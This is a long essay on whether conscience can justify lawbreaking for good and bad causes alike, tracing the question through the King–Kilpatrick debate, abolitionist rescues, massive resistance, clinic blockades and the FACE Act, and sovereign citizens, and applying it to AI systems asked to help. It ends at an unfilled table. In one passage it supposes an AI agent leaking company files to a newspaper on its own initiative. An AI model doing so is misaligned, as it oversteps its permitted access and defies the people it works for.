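# Principled lawbreaking for causes later judged wrong: the symmetry problem for AI

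## The argument from symmetry

Principled lawbreaking is breaking the law because one believes a law or policy is wrong, rather than for private gain. American abolitionists did this when they hid runaway slaves, as did civil-rights activists when they sat at whites-only lunch counters. Others who appealed to conscience when they broke the law include segregationists, people who blockaded abortion clinics, "sovereign citizens" (who deny that the state has authority over them) and officials who defied courts. Some of these disputes now look settled, while others, such as the one over abortion, remain open. According to the symmetry argument, if conscience justifies breaking the law for a good cause, it equally justifies breaking it for a bad one. Philosophers and lawyers have looked for a test that would separate the cases without assuming which cause was right. Such a test now matters to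 the makers of AI systems too, because people on every side of a dispute may ask the same system to help them break a law on principle.

### King and Kilpatrick on television

Martin Luther King faced the argument from symmetry on live television on 26 November 1960, when NBC's *The Nation's Future* held a half-hour debate on whether sit-ins were justifiable. Black students across the South were taking seats at lunch counters that refused to serve them, and staying there. King spoke for the students against James J. Kilpatrick, who edited the *Richmond News Leader* and had written a book defending states' rights against the federal government. King (1960), in *Debate with James J. Kilpatrick on "The Nation's Future"*, opened by defending the ends and means of the sit-ins. He argued that the students pursued equality without violence, and that they respected law so much that they wanted local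 laws to agree with the Constitution and the moral law.

Kilpatrick talked first about property rights and public disorder, then about consistency. He recalled that after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, people had repeatedly told white Southerners to abide by the law and had been aghast at Southern defiance. Now he was hearing King claim a right to obey some laws and disobey others in the name of respect for law.

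King replied that the local segregation laws violated the federal Constitution, so the students were upholding the law of the land. He added, following Augustine, that an unjust law is no law at all. When he mentioned the segregationists' resistance to the 1954 ruling, Kilpatrick cut in: "We thought we were resisting an unjust law, you see." King did not dispute that they had thought so, but he distinguished the two groups by their conduct. He called the white resistance "uncivil disobedience" because it was hateful and violent, and the students' resistance civil disobedience because it was peaceful and loving.

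Kilpatrick then chose a harder example. Less than two weeks earlier, the Louisiana legislature had tried to stop the desegregation of New Orleans schools by seizing control of the school system. After a federal court issued a restraining order against the legislators, state police went to forty-eight elementary schools and ordered a holiday, which the principals ignored. This was part of massive resistance, the campaign Southern politicians had waged since 1956 to prevent court-ordered school desegregation. Kilpatrick asked whether the legislators were not acting on conscience, and therefore justified. King granted that some white Southerners sincerely believed segregation was morally right. He called on them to keep any resistance peaceful, and predicted that "the right point of view will ultimately win."

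Kilpatrick asked three times whether a Supreme Court ruling in favour of the store owners would end the sit-ins. King never said that it would, and asked in return whether Kilpatrick would tell people to obey a ruling against the public worship of God. Kilpatrick said he would use legal means, such as impeaching the justices. He then cited Thomas Jefferson in support of interposition, the claim that a US state may place its own authority between its citizens and a federal act it holds unconstitutional. Within a minute he had recommended obedience and defended a doctrine of resistance. The symmetry argument allows both, since an opponent of King could use it either to discredit the sit-ins or to claim for the South whatever credit the sit-ins had.

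In the last exchange, King was asked whether he reserved for himself the right to decide which laws were just. He answered that conscience can be tested against the insights of saints and prophets and the evidence of disciplines such as psychology, sociology and anthropology, and that any law that "degrades human personality" is unjust. Asked whether he would extend the same right to everyone else, he said only to those who act from conscience and resist in a loving, nonviolent way. Kilpatrick called this a remarkable account of obedience to law, one in which everyone decides for himself.

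Members of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had grown out of the sit-ins, watched the broadcast with the organiser Ella Baker, and some of them left before the end. Baker thought King had not forced himself to work through the issues. That seems a fair criticism, though King had given too many answers rather than too few. He had said that the Constitution was on the students' side, that their manner set them apart, that a proper conscience would condemn segregation, and that time would show who was right. These defences protect different people. His offer to respect any peaceful and conscientious resister extends to a peaceful and conscientious segregationist, but his remark about laws that degrade human personality does not.

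### Civil, uncivil and conscientious

King's contrast between civil and uncivil disobedience has since become standard vocabulary, though its meaning has changed. The most widely used definition comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious but political breach of law, usually meant to change the law or a government policy. This definition does not require the cause to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* entry, the person must hold her convictions sincerely, but she may be mistaken, and even not entirely reasonable. A segregationist who sat down in the road outside an integrated school, waited for the police and went quietly to jail would qualify.

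Philosophers dispute nearly every element of this definition. Rawls wanted people who commit civil disobedience to warn the authorities in advance; critics reply that a warning lets the authorities prevent the act. Some accept secrecy as long as the person later takes responsibility, and so count Edward Snowden's leak of classified surveillance documents as civil disobedience. John Morreall also dropped the requirement of nonviolence, and described an assault on a slave owner chasing a runaway slave as justifiable violent civil disobedience. Each broader definition covers more of the acts people admire, but it also covers acts with the same features that people don't admire.

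Uncivil disobedience is principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, coercive or violent. King used the phrase to condemn such acts, but scholars now mostly use it to describe them and leave open whether they were justified, since it covers sheltering migrants illegally and leaking state secrets as well as sabotage and riots. Hiding a runaway slave also fits this definition.

Conscientious refusal means declining to do what the law requires because one believes it is wrong, whether or not one wants to change the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it as conscientious objection, and its examples range from conscripts who refuse to fight to officials who refuse to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. The boundary between refusal and advocacy is loose. Henry David Thoreau refused to pay his poll tax over slavery and the war with Mexico, and then lectured his neighbours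 on why they should do the same.

### Marshall's comparison and the commission of 1969

In 1965, five years after the debate, Burke Marshall made the symmetry argument, though he was on King's side on segregation. Marshall had run the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division from 1961 to 1964, according to the JFK Library (1964), and had dealt there with Ross Barnett, the governor of Mississippi who defied federal court orders to admit a Black student to the state university. In "The Protest Movement and the Law", published in the *Virginia Law Review*, Marshall wrote that if the decision to break the law really depended on individual conscience, "it is hard to see in law how Dr ..." than Barnett, who also believed deeply in his cause and was willing to go to jail.

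The sentence claims less than it seems to, because it is conditional and concerns only the two men's legal standing. Marshall had another way to distinguish them. *On Civil Disobedience in Recent American Democratic Thought* (Power, 1970), a survey of the American debate, places him among lawyers who held that breaking a local rule is not civil disobedience if federal law or the Constitution later turns out to have protected the rule-breaker. On that view, the sit-in students were claiming legal rights. On this reading, Marshall was warning King's defenders against resting their case on conscience when they had a stronger legal argument.

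Four years later a presidential commission put the comparison to a different use. President Lyndon Johnson (1968) created the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence by *Executive Order 11412* in June 1968, days after the assassination of Robert Kennedy. The commission's report, *To Establish Justice, to Insure Domestic Tranquility* (1969), includes a chapter on civil disobedience, on which the thirteen members could not agree. All thirteen did approve the longer of its two main parts, which the commission's staff had written and which contains Marshall's comparison. The staff introduced the comparison with the general claim that anyone who lets conscience guide obedience must accept all consciences, because "the law cannot distinguish between the consciences of saints and sinners."

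The members split over a shorter statement that seven of them placed in front. The seven wrote that individual belief cannot justify lawlessness in a democracy. If a civil libertarian may disobey in good conscience, they argued, so may a segregationist, "or vice versa", and so may every other group that feels shackled by a law it does not believe in. They thought the result would be anarchy. The only exception they allowed was for one person or a few to break a law to test its constitutionality, while everyone else kept obeying it until the courts had ruled.

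Six members declined to sign, and four of them wrote separately. The Michigan Daily (1969) described their side as a minority report in support of civil disobedience, but the four answered the symmetry argument differently. Patricia Harris, a former ambassador, said that she had disobeyed segregation laws although she knew the Supreme Court had approved them. She found it conceivable that other people felt as deeply about other subjects, and with equal justification. This comes close to accepting the symmetry without being alarmed by it. Senator Philip Hart would tolerate conscientious disobedience if the disobedient used no violence and submitted to the penalty. He treated willingness to be punished as the test of moral conviction. Cardinal Terence Cooke also asked that they exhaust every lawful remedy first. Judge Leon Higginbotham denied that the two sides were alike. He argued that civil-rights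 leaders had accepted their penalties while their powerful opponents often used violence or broke their oaths of office, and that the majority had ignored this difference. He also asked whether every other Black passenger in Montgomery had been obliged to sit at the back of the bus while Rosa Parks litigated.

The chapter also contains a second argument, which is easily confused with the first. The seven predicted that people who weaken the courts by disobedience will find their opponents disobeying in turn, and will soon lose the rights they won. The staff wrote of fanaticism breeding fanaticism. This is a prediction about cause and effect, so evidence can support or undermine it. The staff cited studies of about 300 young Black people who had taken part in civil disobedience in a western city. The studies found almost no delinquency and no school drop-outs among them. For the effect on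 everyone else, the staff relied mainly on India, where protest that threatened public order had become a habitual way of getting a grievance heard. Harris objected that no data before the commission showed a significant link between conscientious disobedience and violence. Massive resistance was also under way four years before the sit-ins spread, so its leaders had not needed the students' example. The symmetry argument itself would hold even if no segregationist had ever heard of King, because it concerns what a person who approves of one act is committed to saying about another.

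### The premises, and where the replies attack

The argument, set out in full below, involves a third party who has to respond to both sides, such as a judge, a commission, or a neighbour whom someone asks for help.

1. A sincere belief that a law is gravely unjust gives a person licence to break it.
2. Some people who serve bad causes hold such beliefs as sincerely as people who serve good ones.
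3. No further fact about the person or the act separates the two groups, if the third party must find it at the time and without judging the cause.
4. The third party may not decide between them on the merits, meaning the moral rightness of the cause, since the merits are exactly what the two sides dispute.
5. So a third party who grants the licence to the good cause must grant it to the bad one.

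The conclusion is conditional and leaves open what to do next. One option is to withdraw the licence from everybody, as the seven commissioners did except for their test cases. Another is to extend it to everybody, and the lawyer Harris Wofford came close to that only weeks after King's debate. In *A Lawyer's Case for Civil Disobedience* (January 1961), he held that citizens should disobey laws that violate free speech or equal protection, and he admitted that this opened a Pandora's box. He quoted two Southern senators assuring each other that segregation was the law of nature and the way God had made the races, and he recalled a Kentucky mayor who urged white citizens to use Gandhi's methods against court-ordered integration. "This doesn't disturb me," Wofford wrote. He argued that open disobedience by people who ask for the penalty is a form of persuasion, and so part of the process by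 which a republic corrects its laws. He also did not expect the jails to fill, since few people like going to jail. The reply is brave, but it protects the mayor's followers on the same terms as the students, and Wofford did not dwell on the harm this persuasion would have done to the Black children whom those followers wanted to keep out of school.

Other replies dispute a step in the argument. The legal reply denies premise 1, that conscience supplies the licence. On this view, the students' licence came from the Constitution. In *Civil Disobedience*, the constitutional lawyer Alexander Bickel (1973) made a version of this reply about the freedom rides, in which activists rode interstate buses through the South in defiance of local segregation. Bickel argued that federal law was already clear but much of the South did not observe it, and that the rides were meant to bring about federal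 enforcement and did. Barnett could not make the same argument, because he was defying federal courts. The reply's weakness is that it depends on what the courts happen to hold. Kilpatrick identified this weakness when he asked what King would do if the Supreme Court ruled for the store owners. Harris had broken laws that the Court had upheld, and the abolitionists who defied the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 were breaking a federal statute.

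Fewer people have disputed premise 2, that some people in bad causes are sincere. King conceded it on air. The argument requires only that some segregationists were sincere, so a critic may well doubt a particular governor's sincerity without refuting the premise. Power thought the inner light was so nearly impossible to discern that others could hardly agree on who had it.

The largest group of replies denies premise 3 and proposes a content-neutral test, which can be applied without judging whether the cause is right. Examples include King's appeal to peaceful manner, Hart's two conditions, and Higginbotham's point about oaths of office. Other replies in this group hold that disobedience is open only to people who lack a vote or a voice, or that what matters is who gets hurt.

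The remaining option is to deny premise 4 and judge the merits. King did so when he said that a law that degrades human personality is unjust. Leslie Dunbar, whose 1964 conference paper Power discusses, attacked two premises together by arguing that the political ends and nonviolent means of mass protest in the South justified it, and that conscience and natural law did not. Anyone who argues from ends must be ready to tell people who disagree which ends are good.

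### What a test would have to do

A test that answers the symmetry argument has to meet three requirements. The first is that people can use it when they have to act. A farmer in 1851 with a fugitive at the door, or a lawyer in 1960 with a student in the office, cannot wait for historians to judge the cause. King's confidence that the right view would win in the end may have been justified, but it gave his audience no way to tell that night which view was right. Power found the same difficulty with secret lawbreaking. He observed that if one excuses people who hid runaway slaves from the duty to act openly, perhaps only later sorting by "winning" historians (his quotation marks) can separate them from other secret lawbreakers.

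The test must also sort the clear cases correctly. It fails if it implies that the abolitionists were wrong or that the Louisiana legislature was right. Abortion can't serve as this kind of check, because thoughtful people still disagree about it. In 1970, Power listed people who secretly broke state abortion laws among those who might claim an exemption from openness, and later lawbreakers blockaded clinics out of the opposite conviction. We can't judge a test by where it places either group, but we can check whether it treats both alike.

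The third requirement is that the test not restate the verdict. Only someone who already knows which laws are unjust can apply the rule "Break only those laws that are truly unjust." King's phrase about degrading human personality is better, but it runs some of the same risk. Kilpatrick had told the same audience that integration would destroy racial characteristics worth preserving, and a segregationist could have borrowed King's phrase to describe that loss. King's best protection was the evidence he wanted to bring in from psychology and the other disciplines, because someone who has not yet taken a side can check findings about what segregation did to people. The requirement therefore rules out circular tests but allows moral judgements based on reasons an opponent could examine.

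### Explaining, helping and acting

An AI system can face the third party's problem in several forms, depending on what the person wants. The system might explain and discuss a subject, such as the history of the sit-ins, the penalty for trespass, or the arguments for and against a tax strike. It might help a person act, for instance by planning a blockade, drafting the statement protesters will read when the police arrive, or working out how to get someone past a checkpoint. Or it might act itself, as when an AI agent with access to a company's files sends them to a newspaper.

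The symmetry problem is mild when an AI system only explains. A library lends the same books to King's students and to Kilpatrick's readers, and few people think it takes part in what they do next. When a system breaks the law itself, that raises further questions about whether it has anything like a conscience and who is responsible for the act. The symmetry argument applies most directly when a system helps a person act. The person holds the conviction and runs the legal risk, while the system provides some of the means and has to respond to a claim of conscience that it can seldom verify.

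Human helpers and AI systems also differ in scale. A friend who agrees to drive a student to a lunch counter makes one decision, about someone the friend knows. An AI system's response reflects a disposition to respond in a certain way to that kind of request, whoever makes it. If the system helps the student because the student is sincere and peaceful, it will also help the Kentucky mayor's followers if they are sincere and peaceful and ask in the same way.

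## Movements that broke the law and claimed conscience

The symmetry argument depends on the assumption that a third party could not tell people in good causes from people in bad ones by looking at what they did. Five movements vary enough to test that assumption. Almost everyone now accepts the causes of the fugitive slave rescues and the civil-rights protests, and almost everyone now rejects the cause of Virginia's resistance to desegregated schools. People still disagree about the cause behind the abortion clinic blockades. Sovereign citizens make a different kind of claim from the other four, because they deny that the law binds them at all.

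### Rescuing fugitive slaves

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a federal crime to help a runaway slave, even in states that had abolished slavery. Anyone who hid a fugitive or obstructed an arrest risked six months in prison and a fine of $1,000, and owed the slaveholder another $1,000 for each person lost. A federal commissioner decided whether the prisoner was a slave, without a jury and without hearing the prisoner's testimony. The commissioner earned ten dollars for sending the prisoner south and five for letting the prisoner go. Marshals could also order bystanders to help, so a Northerner who wanted nothing to do with slavery could break the law by refusing.

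Most people who broke this law did it secretly. The Underground Railroad was a loose network of helpers, many of them free Black Northerners, who sheltered fugitives and passed them on towards Canada. William Still, who ran much of the work in Philadelphia, wrote down the stories of hundreds of fugitives so that separated relatives might find one another, and hid the records in a cemetery building. Secrecy protected helpers from prison and ruinous fines, but it protected the fugitives even more, because they were sent back to slavery if caught.

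Some rescues were public. On 13 September 1858 a deputy federal marshal and slave-catchers from Kentucky seized John Price, a fugitive living in Oberlin, Ohio, and took him to a hotel in nearby Wellington to wait for a southbound train. Hundreds of people surrounded the hotel, some with guns. After several hours a group forced its way in and drove Price back to Oberlin. Nobody was seriously hurt. A professor at the college in Oberlin hid Price until others could get him to Canada.

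A federal grand jury indicted thirty-seven of the rescuers. Prosecutors tried only two, Simeon Bushnell, who was white, and Charles Langston, a Black schoolteacher, and juries convicted both. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens, and Langston told the judge before his sentencing that he had gone to Wellington as "an outlaw of the United States". He said he would do all he could "for any man thus seized and held", whatever the penalty, and that everyone in the courtroom would want the same done for them. The judge sentenced him to twenty days in jail and a $100 fine, and Bushnell to sixty days and $600. Most of the other Oberlin defendants refused bail and spent weeks in jail. Ohio officials charged the slave-catchers with kidnapping, and in July 1859 federal and state officials dropped their remaining cases.

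Ohio's Supreme Court voted three to two against freeing Bushnell and Langston. Chief Justice Joseph Swan cast the deciding vote and held that the Fugitive Slave Act was binding. But he admitted that if a frightened slave begged him for protection, he might forget his allegiance to the law for a moment and hide the slave himself.

Other rescuers used lethal force. When the slaveholder Edward Gorsuch and his party came to Christiana, Pennsylvania, for four fugitives in 1851, armed Black residents fought them off and killed him. The government charged dozens of people with treason, but a jury quickly acquitted the first defendant and prosecutors dropped the treason charges against the rest. The movement therefore included secret helpers, a crowd that stormed a hotel, and people who shot at a slaveholder. Some of them would pass a test that requires openness or nonviolence and others would fail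 it, although all served the same cause.

### Lunch counters and the Birmingham march

The sit-ins that King defended on television had begun on 1 February 1960, when four students from a Black college sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina. Police usually charged sit-in students with trespass or breach of the peace, under ordinary laws that protect any shopkeeper. The courts took years to settle whether the students had broken the law. In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), the Supreme Court threw out the trespass convictions of students who had sat at a South Carolina counter, because a city ordinance required the store to segregate its customers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned segregation at lunch counters, and the Court held that the Act also ended sit-in prosecutions still under appeal.

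The Birmingham campaign of 1963 raised a harder question, because King defied a court order as well as a city ordinance. In *Letter From a Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) replied to white clergymen who had called the protests unwise and untimely, and described how the campaign had prepared. Its leaders had gathered facts about segregation in the city and negotiated with merchants, who promised to take down their racial signs. A few signs came down briefly. Volunteers attended workshops where they asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back and endure jail. The leaders planned the protests for the Easter shopping season so that a boycott would hurt the merchants, then postponed them twice to keep clear of a mayoral election.

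Birmingham required a permit for parades. When a member of the campaign asked for one, Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the police, refused and threatened to send her to the city jail. On 10 April a state judge ordered King and the other leaders not to march without a permit. Two days later, on Good Friday, they marched anyway, and police arrested them. Over the following weeks the police turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them schoolchildren. The trained protesters stayed nonviolent, though some onlookers threw rocks.

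King wrote that requiring a parade permit is not wrong in itself, but becomes unjust when officials use the rule to preserve segregation and stop peaceful protest. He also offered tests of injustice that depend less on religion than his appeal to the moral law does. A law is unjust, he argued, if a majority forces a minority to obey it but does not bind itself, or if it falls on people who had no part in making it because the state denied them the vote. He pointed out that some Alabama counties had Black majorities and not one registered Black voter. He said that people who disobey an unjust law should do so openly and with love, and should willingly accept their punishment. He contrasted them with the "rabid segregationist", who evades or defies the law.

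The Supreme Court reached different results in two cases about the same march. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), it upheld the leaders' contempt convictions by five votes to four, holding that they should have challenged the judge's order in court before disobeying it. King served his five-day sentence that autumn. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of another leader, Fred Shuttlesworth, for parading without a permit, because the ordinance had given officials far too much power to suppress protest. Someone King asked for help on the morning of Good Friday could not have known how the Court would rule on either the order or the ordinance.

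### Massive resistance in Virginia

Virginia's politicians resisted desegregation mainly by passing laws. In June 1954, a month after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, Governor Thomas Stanley promised to "use every legal means at my command to continue segregated schools in Virginia." In February 1956 the legislature adopted interposition as state policy, and Senator Harry Byrd, whose political machine dominated the state, called for massive resistance across the South. Byrd predicted that if the Southern states organised, the rest of the country would in time realise that the South would not accept integration. He was predicting the effect of political power, without appealing to conscience. Kilpatrick later talked on television about resisting an unjust law, but he and his allies in Virginia had built their official case on states' rights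 under the Constitution.

Virginia's legislature passed the Stanley Plan, a package of thirteen statutes, in September 1956. The plan cut off state money to any integrated school and authorised the governor to close it. A state board took over assigning pupils to schools, and did so almost entirely by race. Families could get tuition grants for private schools, which in practice meant segregated ones. Other statutes were meant to hinder the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which was bringing the desegregation lawsuits. The drafters had considered letting the governor or the whole legislature assign pupils, because they assumed no court would jail either. King's volunteers, by contrast, had asked themselves whether they could endure jail.

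Stanley's successor, J. Lindsay Almond, was the first governor to use the power to close schools. In September 1958 he closed nine white schools that federal courts had ordered to admit Black pupils: six in Norfolk, two in Charlottesville and one in Warren County. The Norfolk closures shut out about 10,000 pupils, a third of whom attended no school. Most of these pupils were white, and some of their families sued. On 19 January 1959 a federal court and Virginia's Supreme Court ruled against the closures, though the state judges also criticised the *Brown* decision. Almond gave up his defiance within months, and on 2 February schools in Norfolk and Arlington admitted Black pupils.

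Prince Edward County held out far longer. In 1959 its board refused to fund public schools, and they stayed shut for five years. White children went to a private academy with the help of tuition grants. Black children had no school in the county until a temporary system of free schools opened in 1963. In 1964 the US Supreme Court held that the county had denied Black children the equal protection of the laws, and public schools reopened that autumn.

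Very little of this was lawbreaking the way a sit-in was. An official who locked a school in Norfolk in 1958 was carrying out a state statute. The statute conflicted with the Constitution as the Supreme Court had interpreted it, but legislators commit no crime by passing an unconstitutional law. By 1960 courts had struck down nearly all of the plan's major parts. Prince Edward's supervisors crossed the line more clearly in August 1964, when they met at night and paid out about $180,000 in tuition grants before a court could stop them. A federal appeals court later held them in contempt and ordered them to restore the money. In other Southern states, governors defied court orders more directly, and mobs and bombers attacked Black families.

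Virginia resembles the sit-ins less closely than Kilpatrick suggested, because segregationists there controlled the legislature and rarely needed to break the law. Their most harmful act, closing a county's schools for five years, was mostly a decision not to spend money. A test that examines only lawbreaking would mostly miss it, and an assistant that refused all illegal requests could still have helped draft the Stanley Plan.

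### The clinic blockades of Operation Rescue

Randall Terry founded Operation Rescue in the mid-1980s to stop abortions by blockading the clinics that performed them. Its members sat or lay in front of the doors until the police carried them away. They broke laws against trespass and obstruction, and often violated court injunctions too. The organisation asked participants to pledge nonviolence in word and deed. Terry presented the blockades as successors to the civil-rights sit-ins and summed up his case in a slogan: "If you believe abortion is murder, act like it's murder."

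The comparison with the sit-ins was most explicit in Atlanta, King's home city, where Operation Rescue began a series of blockades during the Democratic National Convention of July 1988. Police had made more than 1,200 arrests there by the autumn. Many of those arrested gave their names only as "Baby Jane Doe" or "Baby John Doe", in solidarity with the unborn, and this kept them in jail for weeks. After an Atlanta jury convicted Terry in 1989, he chose jail over a $1,000 fine and stayed there for several months until an anonymous donor paid the fine. In New York, however, his organisation refused to pay $50,000 that a federal court had imposed for defying an injunction. The evidence that the movement accepted its penalties is therefore mixed.

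The blockades caused patients to miss or delay appointments, and staff had to get past crowds to reach their work. A federal trial court in Virginia found that a delay could endanger patients between the stages of a procedure. The blockaders believed they were preventing a far greater harm, the killing of unborn children, while their opponents saw the blockades as stopping women from exercising a right over their own bodies. Judging which harm was greater requires taking a position on abortion.

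Authorities at first struggled to respond. Local police often could not clear a large blockade quickly, and in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993) the Supreme Court held that clinics could not use an 1871 civil-rights statute against the blockaders. Two months later, an anti-abortion gunman killed the doctor David Gunn outside a clinic in Florida. In 1994, Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act.

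### The FACE Act, the pardons and the church protest

The FACE Act makes it a crime to use force, the threat of force or physical obstruction to injure, intimidate or interfere with people who are obtaining or providing reproductive health services. It covers pregnancy centres that counsel women against abortion as well as clinics that perform it. At the request of religious conservatives in Congress, the Act gives the same protection to worshippers in churches, synagogues and other religious buildings. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to six months for only nonviolent obstruction. The Act is therefore close to a content-neutral test, since it distinguishes offenders by their conduct, regardless of their motives.

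Large blockades became rare after 1994, but smaller ones continued. In October 2020 a group led by Lauren Handy blocked a clinic in Washington, some using chains and ropes. President Joe Biden's Justice Department charged them with violating the FACE Act and with conspiracy against rights, a felony that carries up to ten years in prison. Handy received almost five years, and Joan Andrews Bell, who had taken part in clinic protests since the 1980s, received more than two.

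In January 2025, President Donald Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act. The Justice Department then signalled that it would bring cases under the Act only in "extraordinary circumstances", such as death, serious injury or major property damage, according to *FACE Act Repeal Clears House Committee*, an article from the Standing for Freedom Center, a conservative Christian organisation. In June 2025, the House Judiciary Committee voted 13 to 10 for a bill to repeal the Act. *Chip Roy Pushes for FACE Act Repeal* (Caldwell, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, the Texas Republican Chip Roy, was still asking for a vote of the full House a year later.

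Rep. Chip Roy's main argument is that the government has enforced the FACE Act unequally. According to his office's *Rep. Roy Celebrates the Advancement of the FACE Act Repeal Act* (2025), 97% of prosecutions between 1994 and 2024 targeted anti-abortion activists. That figure cannot establish bias without a count of how often other people committed the same offence. Congress wrote the Act in response to clinic blockades, so most early cases would have involved blockades under any administration. Democrats on the House committee objected to both repeal and the new limits on enforcement. The Pitch's *House committee votes to repeal law that protects abortion clinics, churches* quotes Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing the administration of sending disturbing signals about violence against women.

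The same administration has used the Act's protections for houses of worship against protesters on the left. In September 2025 it sued pro-Palestinian activists over a protest at a New Jersey synagogue the previous November. Organisers had billed the event inside as a spiritual service and real estate fair, and it promoted property in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The suit alleged that demonstrators had assaulted worshippers and disrupted the event with plastic trumpets. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said the limits on abortion cases did not apply to houses of worship, according to Singh (2026), in *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*.

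Judge Katharine Hayden dismissed the suit in early October 2026 and gave the government thirty days to file a better complaint. Higgins (2026) reported in *US judge tosses Trump lawsuit targeting pro-Palestinian protesters in NJ* that Hayden repeatedly distinguished unwelcome or offensive expression from real or threatened violence. She held that the Act does not punish "disruptive, offensive, or hostile advocacy as such" and that the government's reading would turn every shove at such a protest into a federal violation.

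A criminal case in Minnesota raises the same issue with far more at stake for the defendants. On 18 January 2026, eleven days after an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, protesters entered Cities Church in St Paul during a Sunday service. They chanted against one of its pastors, who was then a senior ICE official. In its summary of the case, *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*, the Department of Justice describes a "coordinated takeover-style attack" by about forty people that ended the service and sent congregants fleeing in fear. The defendants describe a peaceful political demonstration. Bower, Columbus and Edwards (2026) noted this striking difference early on in *Minnesota FACE Off*.

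Prosecutors have combined the same two charges that the Biden administration used against Handy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the FACE Act charge could bring up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The defendants' *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*, filed after prosecutors had expanded the indictment, puts the combined maximum at twenty years and argues that the indictment alleges no physical force by any defendant. Another motion claims that the government singled out the protesters for political reasons, the same complaint Roy made from the other side. The former CNN presenter Don Lemon, one of two journalists among the defendants, also challenges the worship clause itself. According to The Daily Signal's *'One of the Greatest Ironies in the Universe'*, his motion argues that Congress's power over interstate commerce does not reach the disruption of worship,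 though an appeals court upheld the Act's clinic provisions under that power in 1996.

St Paul's city attorney declined in June to bring state charges against the Cities Church protesters (Biblical Recorder, *City attorney refuses to prosecute Cities Church protesters*, 2026). The federal case continues. All 38 remaining defendants have pleaded not guilty, and in early November a judge began hearing more than 60 motions (MPR News, *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges*, 2026). The defendants were still asking for dismissal on 9 November (Hoggard, *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest*, 2026).

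The history of the Act suggests that a content-neutral rule won't settle the symmetry problem, because someone still has to decide when to apply it. The Act's wording treats clinics and churches alike, but one administration used it to imprison people who blocked a clinic, and the next pardoned them and charged people who disrupted a church service.

### Sovereign citizens

Sovereign citizens believe that ordinary laws bind them only if they have consented. The movement grew out of American tax protest and far-right groups of the 1970s and has since spread to Canada, Britain and Australia, where some followers call themselves "freemen on the land". In a common version of the theory, the government has created a separate legal entity, or "strawman", whose name is the citizen's name in capital letters. Only the strawman owes taxes and fines, and the living person can disown it with the right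 documents. Followers drive without licences and tell police that they are "travelling", not "driving". They also refuse to pay taxes or debts and send courts large numbers of filings, some now written with AI.

The best-known judicial study of the movement is *Meads v. Meads* (2012), a divorce case in Alberta, Canada. Dennis Meads denied that he had to follow the court's rules and gave it documents that treated him and the capitalised version of his name as two different persons. Associate Chief Justice John Rooke used the case to survey hundreds of similar arguments. He found that the people who used them had no common politics and shared little beyond "a general rejection of court and state authority". Many had bought their arguments from people he called gurus, who sold them as a way to escape debts and taxes. No Canadian court had accepted any of the arguments. Rooke stressed the harm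 to opposing parties, such as Meads's wife, who must spend time and money answering documents that mean nothing in law. He recommended that judges respond with orders to pay costs and, in serious cases, findings of contempt.

In *United States v. Benabe* (2011), a US federal appeals court held that judges should reject sovereign-citizen theories "summarily, however they are presented". In Germany, the *Reichsbürger* ("citizens of the Reich") hold that the German Empire never legally ended and that the present state is illegitimate. In May 2025 the German government banned the largest such group, the self-styled Kingdom of Germany, which had issued its own identity papers and run its own bank, and police arrested its "king", Peter Fitzek. In Australia, a man shot and killed two police officers in August 2025 as they searched a property in rural Victoria. Police named Dezi Freeman, who had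 expressed sovereign-citizen beliefs, as the suspect. Such violence is rare in the movement, whose usual offences involve cars and paperwork, but in 2010 a father and son in the United States also killed two officers, during a traffic stop in Arkansas.

When King said that an unjust law is no law at all, he meant that it had no claim on a person's conscience. He still recognized its legal force, since he told people to accept the punishment for breaking it. Sovereign citizens can sound as if they hold the same position, but they deny the legal force itself, and so deny that a court may punish or even try them. They also differ from King in their reasons for rejecting a law. In his letter, King objected to laws because of what they did to people, and he thought everyone has a moral duty to obey just laws. A sovereign citizen can think a speed limit is sensible and still claim that it does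 not apply to him.

The two claims also need different evidence. That segregation degrades people is a moral claim, which cannot be settled by consulting statutes. The sovereign citizen claims that a name in capital letters creates a second legal person, but this is a claim about what the law is, and it is false. A third party can therefore reject it without judging any moral cause, however sincere the sovereign citizen is. If the sovereign citizen also complains that a tax or a foreclosure is unjust, that complaint needs its own answer.

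A claim that a law is invalid is sometimes correct. Shuttlesworth made such a claim about Birmingham's ordinance and won, but he based it on the Constitution and accepted that the courts would decide it. Interposition is closer to the sovereign citizen's position because it allowed a state to reject the Supreme Court's authority to settle the question, as the sovereign citizen does for himself.

The US Supreme Court distinguished mistakes about the law from objections to it in *Cheek v. United States* (1991). John Cheek, an airline pilot, had stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of tax protesters. The Court held that if he sincerely believed the tax code did not treat his wages as income, he had not wilfully broken the law, however unreasonable the belief. A sincere belief that the code was unconstitutional would not help him, because it showed that he knew what the code required.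 From the standpoint of conscience, it is odd that sincerity could excuse a man who misunderstood the law but not one who understood it and objected on principle. Cheek was retried after the ruling, and a second jury convicted him.

### The five movements compared

The table describes the typical conduct of each movement and notes the main exceptions.

| Movement | Openness | Violence | Acceptance of penalty | Access to the vote | Who was harmed |
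|---|---|---|---|---|---|
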